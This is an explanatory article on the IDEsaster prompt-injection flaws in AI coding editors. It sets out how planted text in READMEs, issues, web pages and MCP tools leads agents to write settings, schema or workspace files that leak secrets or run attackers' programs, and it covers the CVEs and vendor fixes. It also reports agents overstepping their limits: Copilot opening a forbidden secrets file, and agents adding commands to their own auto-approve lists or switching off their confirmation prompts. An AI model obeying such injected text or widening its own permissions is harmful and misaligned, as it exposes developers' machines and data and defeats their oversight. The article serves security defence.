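# IDEsaster: the prompt-injection flaws in AI coding editors disclosed in December 2025

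## What was disclosed, and what an AI coding editor is

IDEsaster is security researcher Ari Marzouk's name for a set of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. He made them public in early December 2025. His main finding is that an attacker who gets text into the language model's input can lead it to write an ordinary project file, which the editor then acts on by sending private data out or running a program. Neither step has to involve a bug in the usual sense, because these tools are designed to write files and editors have acted on files of this kind for years.

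### Editors, agents and workspaces

An integrated development environment (IDE), or editor for short, is a program in which developers write, run and test code. Well-known examples are Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the JetBrains products and Zed. An editor also checks code for errors as the developer types, starts helper programs, and reads some of its settings from files inside the project. A settings file can specify the location on disk of a program for the editor to run.

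AI coding tools sit on top of these older programs, and the older program is called the base editor. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) distinguishes GitHub Copilot, a plug-in that developers install into an editor they already have, from Cursor and Windsurf, which are editors with the AI built in. Cursor's own base editor is VS Code, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). Claude Code fits this description less closely because, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it runs in a terminal, the window where developers type commands. Marzouk's research includes such assistants because they can work together with an editor.

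The AI part is a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches pages on the developer's behalf. A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, and each request for the host program to carry out an action is a tool call. Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents* gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent calls a search tool and a file-reading tool to find the test and the surrounding code, an editing tool to change the code, and then the terminal to run the test again. The output of every call goes back into the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next step. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* calls this cycle the agent loop. The loop may involve a few file reads for a small question or many rounds for a large job.

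The agent works in a workspace, which is the project folder or folders open in the editor. Usually there is one folder, but several related projects can be open together (Microsoft, *Multi-root Workspaces*). The workspace matters for security because many tools give the agent more freedom inside it than outside, and because it holds settings files and often passwords and access keys as well as source code. In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) followed up one developer's complaint that Copilot had opened a file of secrets despite a rule against it. They set up a similar project and asked Copilot for help with a database connection. After two rounds of debugging, Copilot read the secrets file and tried to change it.

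An editor can ask the user to confirm a tool call before it runs, which is called human approval. Confirming every call is tiresome. For this reason, VS Code in 2025 didn't ask for confirmation before reading a file, according to *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, by a GitHub security researcher. Auto-approval means letting some calls run without asking. It may be a default or a setting that the user has switched on. Many developers in 2026 run their agents with it on, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for developers. An agent running this way has roughly the same powers over the machine as the developer.

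### How outsiders' text reaches the agent

To be useful, a coding agent has to read the project as well as its user's requests. Other people wrote most of a typical project, including colleagues, the developers of borrowed libraries, and strangers who sent in corrections. GitHub's researcher traced what happens when a user asks Copilot about an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on a project's page. VS Code sends the model the question along with relevant files from the open project, information about the user and the files in use, and a description of every available tool. The model replies with a tool call to fetch the issue, and the text of the issue then becomes part of the conversation. On a public project, a stranger may have written that text without ever having access to the developer's computer.

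Prompt injection is text placed in material like this that the model then follows as an instruction. The Hacker News (2025) interviewed Marzouk for its report on the disclosure and included his list of places where such text can appear. Inside a project, these include README files (the introductory page that comes with most projects), comments in the source code, and file names. The security company Tenable documented a file-name case in version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, where the editor appended a file's name to the user's prompt and the model followed it as an instruction. This did not work on every attempt, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*.

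Rule files hold standing instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, such as rules on coding style. An attacker who can add a rule file to a project therefore needs little or no trickery to get the agent to follow malicious instructions.

Malicious instructions can also come from web pages. A developer pastes in a URL so that the agent can read documentation, and the page contains instructions in an HTML comment, in text hidden by styling, or in invisible Unicode characters. The developer may have looked at the page first and seen nothing wrong.

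The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that supplies them, for example by giving the agent access to a database or a GitHub account. A malicious server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, which security researchers call tool poisoning. A server can also be changed to do something malicious after the user has approved it (a "rug pull"). Even a trustworthy server can deliver an attack if it fetches something an attacker wrote, such as a proposed code change on a public project. Marzouk advises users to connect only to trusted servers, but because that does not prevent this last kind of attack, he also tells them to trace where each tool gets its data.

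### Why a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it will distinguish its user's request from a sentence in somebody's README. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the same month as Marzouk's, explains this by comparison with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

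A language model has no such separation. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next. VS Code labels the messages it sends to the Copilot service as system instructions, user messages or tool output, but according to GitHub's researcher, the service then has them "blended into a single text prompt". Developers can train a model to give more weight to the user's words than to a tool's output, and they can mark off outside text. David C considers both measures worthwhile, but sees them as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. They make an attack less likely to succeed, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

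He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can manipulate into acting on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers a language model inherently confusable and thinks its designers should plan for that.

In GitHub's tests in 2025, tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all strong models at the time, into doing something quite different from what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but it could still be tricked reliably. Much newer models have replaced all three, so these results don't measure today's failure rate. Microsoft's current guidance, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, still tells developers not to assume that working through a security checklist eliminates prompt injection.

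Marzouk starts from the same assumption and asks what a misled agent can then do. He criticizes the design around the model. He told The Hacker News that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", meaning their account of what could go wrong and through whom. They treated the base editor's features as safe because those features had been there for years. But during those years a person decided what went into a settings file, and an agent can now write one by itself.

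Akhond and colleagues, who cite IDEsaster as a new class of vulnerability, reached a view compatible with Marzouk's from very different evidence. They collected 446 Reddit posts in which developers described security or privacy problems with AI coding tools, and sorted the problems into ten categories. Seven of the ten arose from the design of the system, where Marzouk was also looking, two from the language model, and one from both. The posts are complaints, mostly unconfirmed, and the categories reflect what people on Reddit chose to write about.

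### The disclosure and its numbers

According to *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a Resilient Cyber podcast episode with Marzouk (spelled Marzuk in some sources), he has spent a decade in offensive security, including at Israeli military intelligence, the spyware company NSO Group and Salesforce, and now reportedly works for Microsoft. Microsoft makes two of the affected products, VS Code and GitHub Copilot. The research took him about six months. He reported more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten products, and 24 of the vulnerabilities have a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Every application he tested was vulnerable, which he called his most surprising result.

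His post on the research explains the attacks through three case studies. In two of them the attacker runs code on the victim's machine, and in the other the attacker steals data. The table matches the products he listed as affected with the CVEs named in the case studies.

| Product | What it is | CVEs in the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | AI editor based on VS Code | 3 |
| Roo Code | Extension for VS Code | 3 |
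| GitHub Copilot | Plug-in for existing editors | 2 |
| JetBrains Junie | Agent for JetBrains editors | 1 |
| Zed | Editor with its own agent | 1 |
| Kiro | AI editor from Amazon | None |
| Claude Code | Terminal agent from Anthropic | None |
| Windsurf | AI editor | None |
| Cline | Extension for VS Code | None |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal agent from Google | None |

The case studies include ten of the 24 CVEs, and Marzouk credits one of those ten to another researcher. A missing CVE is weak evidence that a product was safe, because vendors differ in what they register. Kiro and Claude Code, for example, both appear in the case studies without one. Marzouk also lists Windsurf, Cline and Gemini CLI as affected, but none of the CVEs in his case studies is for these products, so readers have no public record there to check that claim against.

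The totals also count the same weakness more than once, since a weakness found in three products gets three CVEs. The ten named CVEs follow just three patterns of attack. Some of the 30-odd findings also rely on techniques that were already public. Earlier attacks typically targeted the agent's own configuration or a flaw in one of its tools, while Marzouk's new class of attack uses the base editor's legitimate features. Only some of the "more than 30 vulnerabilities" belong to that new class.

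Several of the CVEs were public from June 2025 onwards, months before the December disclosure. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed one of the two Copilot flaws in August. On 25 August, GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced a GitHub post that described how an agent's edit to a settings file could take effect before the user had reviewed it. The post named two outside researchers, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, who had reported the same underlying problem. In December, Marzouk mainly added the common explanation. Flaws that had looked like separate mistakes by different companies shared a cause in the base editor, which gave a reason to expect the same problem in products that nobody had examined yet.

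Maloyan and Namiot later wrote that IDEsaster documented more than 30 CVEs, which conflates the two totals. They also included a flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, among its results, although The Hacker News had reported that flaw as a separate discovery from the same period.

Marzouk did not publish his attack prompts because some vendors had still not fixed the flaws 90 days after he reported them. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that outsiders cannot simply rerun his tests on the products that have no public record. It may not have delayed attackers for long. The Resilient Cyber episode describes the attacks as possible without a state's resources, and the data theft as a matter of fairly simple prompting.

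## How injected text reaches a feature that leaks data or runs code

Marzouk divides the attack into three steps: an attacker's text enters the model's context, the agent uses its tools to follow the instructions in that text, and a feature of the base editor acts on what the agent has written. Each step exploits a false assumption.

### From text to tool to editor

Suppose a developer asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar project. The model receives the request along with some of the project's files, one of which contains the attacker's text, and it responds with a tool call the developer never asked for. This breaks the assumption that the model will act only on its user's wishes. GitHub's researcher noticed that models often ignored a malicious instruction until he worded it more persuasively. But an injection that worked once was likely to work again, because VS Code set the model to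 give its least random output, which is useful for coding.

The program that hosts the agent now has a request to read or write a file, with no indication of whether the developer or the injected text prompted it. The program applies its approval rules, which may depend on the tool and the file's location, and then carries out the call. VS Code saved each edit to disk before showing the developer buttons to keep or undo it, so the "keep" button did nothing. An edit inside the project could therefore do harm before the developer had looked at it, which vendors had assumed was impossible.

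The base editor detects the changed file and handles it as it always has, which may mean downloading something, reloading its settings or starting a helper program. The result is a web request or a running program. The designers of these features assumed that any change to the project's settings was made by a person entitled to make it.

VS Code's Workspace Trust feature lets users open projects from strangers in a restricted mode, which limits some settings and stops tasks from running automatically. Restricted mode also disables Copilot Chat, so anyone using Copilot in a folder has already chosen to trust that folder before the agent makes any edits.

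### Earlier attacks and the shared base editor

Marzouk distinguishes his attacks from earlier ones, which also begin with injected text but then use a faulty tool or the agent's own settings. Johann Rehberger documented several of these earlier attacks on his security blog, Embrace The Red, in August 2025. One involved Amazon Q Developer, a VS Code extension with a tool that was supposed to get the developer's consent before running commands. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger showed that injected text could make the tool run commands without that consent. The fault was in the tool, and the attack did not rely on the base editor.

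Kiro stored the list of commands its agent could run without asking in a project settings file that the agent could edit. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, a misled agent could add every command to the list and then run whatever the attacker wanted. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, acknowledged in a security bulletin that Kiro did not ask for confirmation in either its Autopilot or its Supervised mode. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger reported much the same problem with the coding agent Amp.

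Attacks like these affect one product at a time. Kiro's list of trusted commands has no effect on Amp, which has its own. But a VS Code feature is also present in Cursor, which is built on VS Code, and available to extensions such as Copilot and Roo Code. The same line in the same settings file can have the same effect in all of them, so a vendor can be exposed even if it wrote none of the code involved.

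Two flaws in Cursor versions before 1.3.9 relied on the same gap in its approval rules, which let the agent write files without approval. In the flaw catalogued by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the agent created its own configuration file for MCP servers. In the other, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), it created a VS Code settings file. Marzouk classifies the MCP flaw as an old kind of attack and the settings flaw as a new one, but one release fixed both.

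Marzouk described his attack chains to The Hacker News as "universal". The word fits the editor feature better than the whole chain, because the attacker first has to get past each product's own models, tools and approval rules. A vendor can also change a default it inherited.

### A JSON file that sends data out

JSON is a plain-text format for structured data, and many development tools keep their settings in it. A JSON file can name a schema, a set of rules about what the file may contain, and the schema can be at a web address. The editor downloads the schema automatically so that it can check the file and help the developer fill it in. According to a reply in *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, turning these downloads back on restores suggestions, explanations on hovering and error checks for common project files.

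The download is a web request to whatever address the file gives. An agent that writes the file also chooses the address, so the request can carry something the agent has read, such as an access key, to a server the attacker controls. According to Marzouk, the editor can send the request while the developer is still previewing the edit. Rejecting the edit may therefore not prevent the leak.

The attack exfiltrates data without needing to run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. The products with CVEs for it are built on VS Code or JetBrains editors. *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that Cursor had schema downloads on by default, that its agent could edit JSON files, and that the resulting request did not need the user's confirmation.

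For the other two products, the public record points to the agent's tools. NVD's *CVE-2025-53097 Detail* says that Roo Code's search tool ignored a setting meant to keep it inside the workspace. An attacker could use the tool to read a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, and VS Code's schema feature would then send out the contents. For Junie, the JetBrains agent, *CVE-2025-58335* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says only that the project-search function could disclose information. Two of the three CVEs for this attack thus concern a faulty tool, which Marzouk associates with the older chains.

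This doesn't refute his argument, because the attack doesn't require the faulty search tools. The Hacker News says it works with either a vulnerable reading tool or a legitimate one, and the workspace itself often contains secrets. The search flaws increased what an attacker could steal. A vendor could also fix its search tool and close the CVE without changing the editor's automatic download.

### A settings file that starts a program

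Editors run outside programs for some tasks, and a settings file in the project can specify where such a program is. VS Code has a setting for the location of the program that checks the syntax of PHP code, and JetBrains editors have one for Git, which keeps a project's version history. If an agent changes one of these settings to point to the attacker's file, the editor will run that file the next time it tries to use the original program.

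This is remote code execution, and it is more serious than the schema leak because the attacker's program can do almost anything the developer can, such as read files outside the project or install more software. The agent doesn't need permission to use the terminal, because the editor starts the program.

The PHP setting is only one example. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025), on Roo Code, refers to "multiple ways" of running code through VS Code's settings files, so a vendor that blocked only the PHP setting would have left the others open.

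The problem also extends beyond VS Code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) reports that the agent in Zed, a separate base editor, could create or change a project configuration file in a way that led to commands running without the required approval. The entry doesn't specify the setting involved, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't establish an exact match with the PHP case. The evidence for JetBrains is weaker. The Hacker News gives the JetBrains project file as one of the two targets, but none of the four CVEs it lists for this attack is for JetBrains' own agent.

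### A workspace file that holds the same settings

When a developer opens several folders together, VS Code can list them in a workspace file, which can also hold settings for them, much as an ordinary settings file does. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025), VS Code creates an untitled workspace file automatically, so a developer may have one without choosing to save it.

Cursor had already restricted its agent's access to the ordinary settings file when this second location was found. MITRE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025) describes the workspace file as a way around the earlier fix, since a misled agent could write the same kind of setting there and again run code. Roo Code had a similar gap, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail*. It protected VS Code's usual settings folder but did not protect workspace files in the same way.

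The list of folders also determines what counts as inside the workspace, where many agents have more freedom. Marzouk points out that an agent that can edit the file can add another folder, whose contents then count as part of the project. This limits the protection offered by a rule that confines the agent to the workspace.

The workspace file uses the format of VS Code, the base editor in this case, and the impact is again remote code execution. GitHub Copilot also has a CVE for this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) refers to "improper access control" in Copilot and VS Code but doesn't mention workspace files; the link between the CVE and those files comes from Marzouk's account.

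### What the attacks depend on

The injection has to succeed, and it sometimes doesn't, as with Tenable's file-name attack. The Roo Code advisory rates the schema leak as moderate because it requires an injection. But this requirement limits attackers less than it seems to, because coding agents routinely read text written by strangers, and an attacker who plants instructions in a popular project doesn't need them to work on every visitor.

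The two attacks that run code also need the agent to write a file without anyone stopping it. The Hacker News reports that they depend on auto-approved writes and that auto-approval was the default for files inside the workspace. That was true of several tools, but according to the individual records, the reason the write went through varied by product.

| Product | File the agent could write | Why the user's approval did not prevent it | Source |
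|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Settings file | Copilot wrote to the workspace without asking | Embrace The Red |
| Cursor | Settings file | Cursor asked before changing an existing file of this type, but not before creating one | MITRE |
| Roo Code | Settings file | The user had auto-approved writes | MITRE |
| Zed | Project configuration file | The agent could bypass the permission check | INCIBE |
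| Roo Code | Workspace file | The user had auto-approved writes | NVD |

Copilot and Cursor users were therefore exposed by default. Roo Code users were exposed only if they had turned on auto-approval. Zed had an approval check, but it failed. If a preview is enough to trigger the schema leak, as Marzouk reports, that attack requires less than any of the others.

The attacks also differ in when the code runs. The Hacker News reports that the code-execution attacks work without the user reopening the workspace, while Roo Code's advisory on workspace files refers to tasks that run when the user reopens it. Both can be true because VS Code reloads its settings as soon as they change, but a task may not run until the folder opens.

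Attacks that require auto-approval would be less of a threat if few developers used it. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2025) reports a survey of AI editor users, 64 of whom used auto-approval. Of these, 49 understood the risks, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it. The sample was small (the paper gives its size as both 124 and 112) and came from professional networks and online forums, so it can't establish how common auto-approval is. But it suggests that warning people about the risk would not be enough to change the habit.

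### How new the attack was

The earlier report closest to Marzouk's is Rehberger's August 2025 post on Embrace The Red, *GitHub Copilot*. It described how a misled agent could edit VS Code's project settings file to turn off all of Copilot's confirmation requests, then run terminal commands by itself. Marzouk calls this fundamentally different from his own attack, in which the agent's permissions stay unchanged and the editor starts the program.

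The difference affects who is at risk. Turning off Copilot's confirmations only helps an attacker whose victim uses Copilot, whereas the helper-program setting belongs to the base editor. But both attacks involve the same unapproved write to the same settings file, and they share a single CVE. In his post, Rehberger thanked Marzouk for apparently discovering the flaw in parallel.

Rehberger had also partly anticipated the broader point. When Microsoft asked whether he had anything to add, he mentioned other files that the agent could write to, including VS Code's task file, which holds commands for the editor to run. The task file is a feature of the base editor, so it fits Marzouk's new class. In June 2026, Amazon disclosed that Kiro's agent could write to the same file and have commands run when the user opened the folder, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026).

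The Cuckoo Attack paper is a harder test of Marzouk's claim because it presents attacking through configuration files as a general method. Liu and colleagues identified eleven files that can contain commands and that developers commonly let agents edit, including VS Code's settings and task files and files that control how a project is built. An attacker gets the agent to put a command in one of these files, and the command runs later when the editor or a build tool uses the file. This is very close to Marzouk's settings-file attack, and the paper came out about three months before his disclosure.

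The researchers demonstrated a narrower attack from start to finish, using only the file that configures MCP servers, which Marzouk would count among the agent's own settings. It succeeded in eight of the nine combinations of agent and editor they tested. It failed in Cursor, probably because Cursor filtered out the method they used to join their command to a legitimate one. They expected Cursor to remain vulnerable through other configuration files but did not demonstrate this.

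In the researchers' scenario, the developer asks the agent to install an MCP server from a copy whose instructions the attacker has altered. Installing the server requires the agent to edit the configuration file, so the edit looks normal. The command then runs each time the server starts. In Marzouk's attacks, by contrast, the developer never requested the edit, and the effect can be immediate.

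Users have a harder time spotting a problem when they approve an edit they requested. With the strictest settings, the products required users to approve between one and five steps. In Cline, only one of up to four approvals concerned the malicious instruction, and the rest were for a genuine installation. Several products also summarised the edit without showing what the agent would write.

The dates suggest that the two projects developed in parallel. Liu and colleagues first reported their findings to a body that assigns CVEs on 11 June 2025, the same day the US database published Cursor's schema flaw. The Roo Code record on settings files followed in early July, two months before the paper. The idea that an agent could plant commands in an editor's configuration was therefore already published before Marzouk's December post, though the case studies behind the post were partly public before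 the paper.

His claim to novelty is strongest for the schema leak. The Cuckoo paper lists files that can contain commands, but any JSON file can send data out by naming a schema, without containing a command. A vendor that restricted the agent's access to every file on the list would still have been open to this attack.

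## How the vendors responded

Vendors fixed all ten flaws with CVEs in Marzouk's case studies before he published his research in December 2025. The table lists the date each CVE became public, the first version with the fix, and the severity score out of 10.

| Case study | Product | CVE | Public in 2025 | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema leak | Cursor | 2025-49150 | 11 June | 0.51.0 | 5.9, medium |
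| Schema leak | Roo Code | 2025-53097 | 27 June | 3.20.3 | 5.9, medium |
| Schema leak | JetBrains Junie | 2025-58335 | 28 August | 252.284.50 and parallel builds | 5.5, medium (JetBrains); 7.5, high (NVD) |
| Settings file | Roo Code | 2025-53536 | 7 July | 3.22.6 | 8.1, high |
| Settings file | Cursor | 2025-54130 | 5 August | 1.3.9 | 7.5, high |
| Settings file | Zed | 2025-55012 | 11 August | 0.197.3 | 8.5, high (newer scale) |
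| Settings file | GitHub Copilot | 2025-53773 | 12 August | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 | 7.8, high |
| Workspace file | Roo Code | 2025-58372 | 5 September | 3.26.0 | 8.1, high (GitHub); 9.8, critical (NVD) |
| Workspace file | Cursor | 2025-61590 | 3 October | 1.7 | 7.5, high |
| Workspace file | GitHub Copilot | 2025-64660 | 20 November | VS Code 1.106.2 | 8.0, high (at first 5.7, medium) |

Amazon's August fix for Kiro has no CVE. Neither does the schema leak in Copilot, although VS Code now has a setting that limits schema downloads to trusted domains. Windsurf, which Marzouk also lists as affected, appears to have published no advisory or statement about his findings.

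### Cursor's three fixes

Cursor stopped the schema leak by turning off automatic schema downloads, a default it had inherited from VS Code. Since version 0.51.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), the editor has downloaded schemas only if the user turns the feature on. A misled agent can still write a JSON file that names an attacker's address, but the editor won't contact that address while the feature is off.

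The settings-file flaw got a narrower fix. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) traces it to a gap in Cursor's approval rules, which version 1.3.9 closed. The editor still acted on settings that name a program to run. The update only made it harder for the agent to add such a setting to one particular file.

Less than two months later, on 3 October, Cursor's third CVE became public, this time for the workspace file. MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) calls it a bypass of the August CVE, and Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7.

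A rule that protects named files doesn't protect any file missing from its list. VS Code accepts settings from several places, so Cursor's developers had to know all of them. The schema fix didn't have this weakness because it switched off the feature that sends the request, so it didn't matter which JSON file the agent wrote.

Roo Code dealt with the same three problems between June and September. Its developers fixed the settings-file flaw in July, as recorded in MITRE's *Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution via .vscode/settings.json* (2025), but had to extend the protection to workspace files in September, according to MITRE's *Roo Code* (2025). Their fix for the schema leak was weaker than Cursor's. MITRE's *Roo Code extension vulnerable to Potential Information Leakage via JSON Schema* (2025) describes a fix to the file-search tool and claims only that it reduces the damage.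 VS Code's automatic download stayed on, so an agent could still leak a secret from inside the project. The fixes differed partly because Cursor ships its own copy of the base editor, whereas Roo Code is an extension to Microsoft's editor.

### Microsoft's second attempt

Microsoft fixed the first Copilot flaw on 12 August, the same day it released *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). On 20 November it released VS Code 1.106.2 to fix another. A week later Marzouk wrote on X that he had bypassed the first fix and that the November update was Microsoft's response.

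Unlike Cursor, Microsoft didn't describe the second flaw as a bypass. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft classed the August flaw as command injection. Microsoft classed the November one as improper access control, and its November advisory doesn't mention the earlier CVE. The connection therefore rests on Marzouk's account, but he was well placed to know, since Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits him along with two other researchers, Tarek Nakkouch and AmeenBasha M K. If the three worked separately, the second flaw probably wasn't very hard to find, but the advisory doesn't say whether they did.

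The August record was also easy to misread. Rehberger had described the attack in VS Code, but *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, which is a different program despite the similar name. A developer who looked for VS Code in the list of affected products would not have found it.

Microsoft also corrected its first description of the November flaw, which it had called a "security feature bypass" and scored 5.7 (medium). On 25 November it changed the description to remote code execution and the score to 8.0, according to the change history on OpenCVE. The original score was based on an attacker being able to alter data but not read private information or disrupt the machine. That makes little sense for an attack that lets someone run their own program, and the revised score includes all three kinds of harm.

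Microsoft described the changes as informational because the update itself was the same and customers who had installed it didn't need to do anything more. But many organisations install the most severe fixes first, and for five days this one looked less urgent than it was.

### What the schema fix cost Cursor's users

After Cursor turned off schema downloads, one user lost editing help for JSON files. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, the user agreed that turning the feature off had been "the correct and responsible decision", but called coding without it "truly horrible".

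VS Code had by then added a middle option, a list of domains from which the editor may download schemas. A developer could allow a well-known public collection of schemas and block everything else. In mid-2026 Cursor still didn't have this setting. A Cursor employee confirmed this and couldn't give a date for adding it.

The employee suggested leaving downloads off except in trusted projects. The user pointed out that this wouldn't limit what a misled agent could read elsewhere on the computer and send out. The employee agreed that it was "not a full security control" and that a list of domains would be the proper solution.

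Switching the feature on project by project also leaves a risk, because even a trusted project can expose the agent to strangers' text through a bug report or a web page. The switch is in the project's settings file, so Cursor's safer default depends partly on whether its later fixes stop the agent from changing that file without approval.

Vendors often prefer to restrict the agent, partly because switching off a feature of the base editor affects every user, including those whose agent has never read a malicious instruction. Switching off the feature is the more thorough fix, but some of those users will turn it back on.

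### Who is responsible

The vendors agreed that users needed some protection, but differed over how much users should have to protect themselves. Anthropic initially put much of the burden on users. In November 2025, it warned in *VS Code Extension (Beta)* that Claude Code, with automatic edits turned on, might be able to change configuration files that the editor would then execute, and that this could bypass Claude Code's permission prompts for terminal commands. It advised users to open untrusted projects in VS Code's restricted mode, approve edits manually, and take care to use only trusted prompts.

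The warning describes the risk accurately, and a user who followed all of it would be much safer. But it does not help people who never read the page, or who know the risk and leave auto-approval on anyway, as many did in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

Claude Code's current documentation also describes a technical limit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code*, the agent in one of its automatic modes edits "most files" in the workspace without asking, and those words link to a list of protected paths. This is better than a warning alone if the list includes the base editor's settings and workspace files.

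Manual approval, which Anthropic recommended in 2025, is no longer the default. New sessions now normally start in Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Anthropic still tells people working with untrusted content to check proposed changes to critical files, and acknowledges in its current security guidance that no system is completely immune.

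Amazon Web Services (AWS) responded to the earlier reports about Kiro and Amazon Q Developer with a bulletin on 7 October 2025, more than two months after releasing the last of the fixes. In the bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS thanks Embrace The Red, the security company HiddenLayer, and MaccariTA (Marzouk's online name), but doesn't say who found which flaw. The bulletin covers code execution through Kiro's editor and MCP settings files, but not the schema leak.

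From version 0.1.42, Kiro's agent has to ask the user before it makes such changes in Supervised mode. AWS did not promise the same confirmation in Autopilot mode, although the flaw had affected both modes. The bulletin lists 0.1.42 as both the fixed version and the affected version.

AWS argued that the attacks had demanding preconditions. It said the Kiro attack required "local system access to inject instructions", and some Amazon Q attacks required an open chat and intentional access to a malicious file. It also asked customers to choose security controls under a "shared responsibility" model, in which the provider secures its service and customers secure their use of it.

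Microsoft made a similar case for the November Copilot flaw. An attacker would have to place a malicious file in the project, and the user would then have to trust the file and ask Copilot for help. These conditions do matter, since a developer who never opens other people's code with an agent is at much less risk. Developers who turn on auto-approval have also accepted some of the danger.

The researchers reply that most of these conditions describe normal use. Developers open other people's projects all the time, and users are meant to ask Copilot for help. Folder trust is also a poor safeguard, because Copilot Chat works only in trusted folders, and the user may have trusted the folder long before a stranger's bug report entered the conversation. AWS's phrase "local system access" is particularly odd, because AWS was responding to the Embrace The Red post about text planted in material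 that the agent reads.

The vendors' argument is strongest for Roo Code, where users had to turn on automatic writes first, and weak for Cursor and Copilot, where the attacks worked with the default settings. Microsoft's response to the November flaw also weakens the argument. Microsoft treated the flaw as a vulnerability, fixed it and raised its score, even though the user had to trust the project first.

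### Why the severity scores differ

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly it affects privacy, data and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

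Some of the differences in scores reflect how much harm the flaws can do. The schema leaks in Cursor and Roo Code score 5.9 because they expose information but don't let the attacker run a program. Other differences come from how people answered the scoring questions, which suit ordinary software better than an agent that reads strangers' text.

JetBrains rated the severity of the Junie flaw at 5.5, treating it as a difficult local attack that required user interaction, while NVD rated it at 7.5, treating it as an easy network attack that required none. GCVE's copy of the record includes both assessments. It isn't obvious whether "local" or "network" is right, because an attacker can put text online that an agent on someone else's computer reads later.

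The severity scores for Roo Code's workspace-file flaw are similarly split. GitHub, which issued the CVE, considered the attack difficult and scored the flaw 8.1. NVD considered the attack easy, and that difference alone raised the score to 9.8 (*CVE-2025-58372*). NVD's score is in the most severe category, although the flaw affected only people who had turned on automatic writes.

The settings-file flaws in Cursor and Roo Code are an even clearer example. Their CVSS answers are identical except that the attacker supposedly needs a low level of privileges for Cursor and none for Roo Code, which gives Roo Code 8.1 and Cursor 7.5. But of the two, only Cursor exposed its users by default, so the flaw is probably more serious for a typical Cursor user. Zed's 8.5 isn't comparable with these scores because GCVE's *Zed AI Agent Remote Code Execution* (2025) uses CVSS 4.0, a newer version with different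 questions and a different formula.

### Whether anyone used the flaws

No official report describes an attacker exploiting any of these flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation in the CVE records for nine of the ten. The public records cited here give no exploitation status for the tenth, Cursor's schema flaw. Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the November Copilot flaw and that exploitation was "less likely".

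This evidence is weaker than it may seem because CISA made each of the nine assessments within three days of the CVE's publication, before attackers had had much time to use the information. But later estimates are also low. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It gave the Junie flaw about 0.2% in November 2026, and the second Copilot flaw less than 0.1% in June, according to CIRCL's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), a record from Luxembourg's computer security centre.

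These attacks may be hard to notice because they look like the editor's normal activity. The lack of reports is good reason to doubt that attackers used these flaws widely in 2025, but a few targeted thefts could have gone unnoticed.

### Reports that never became CVEs

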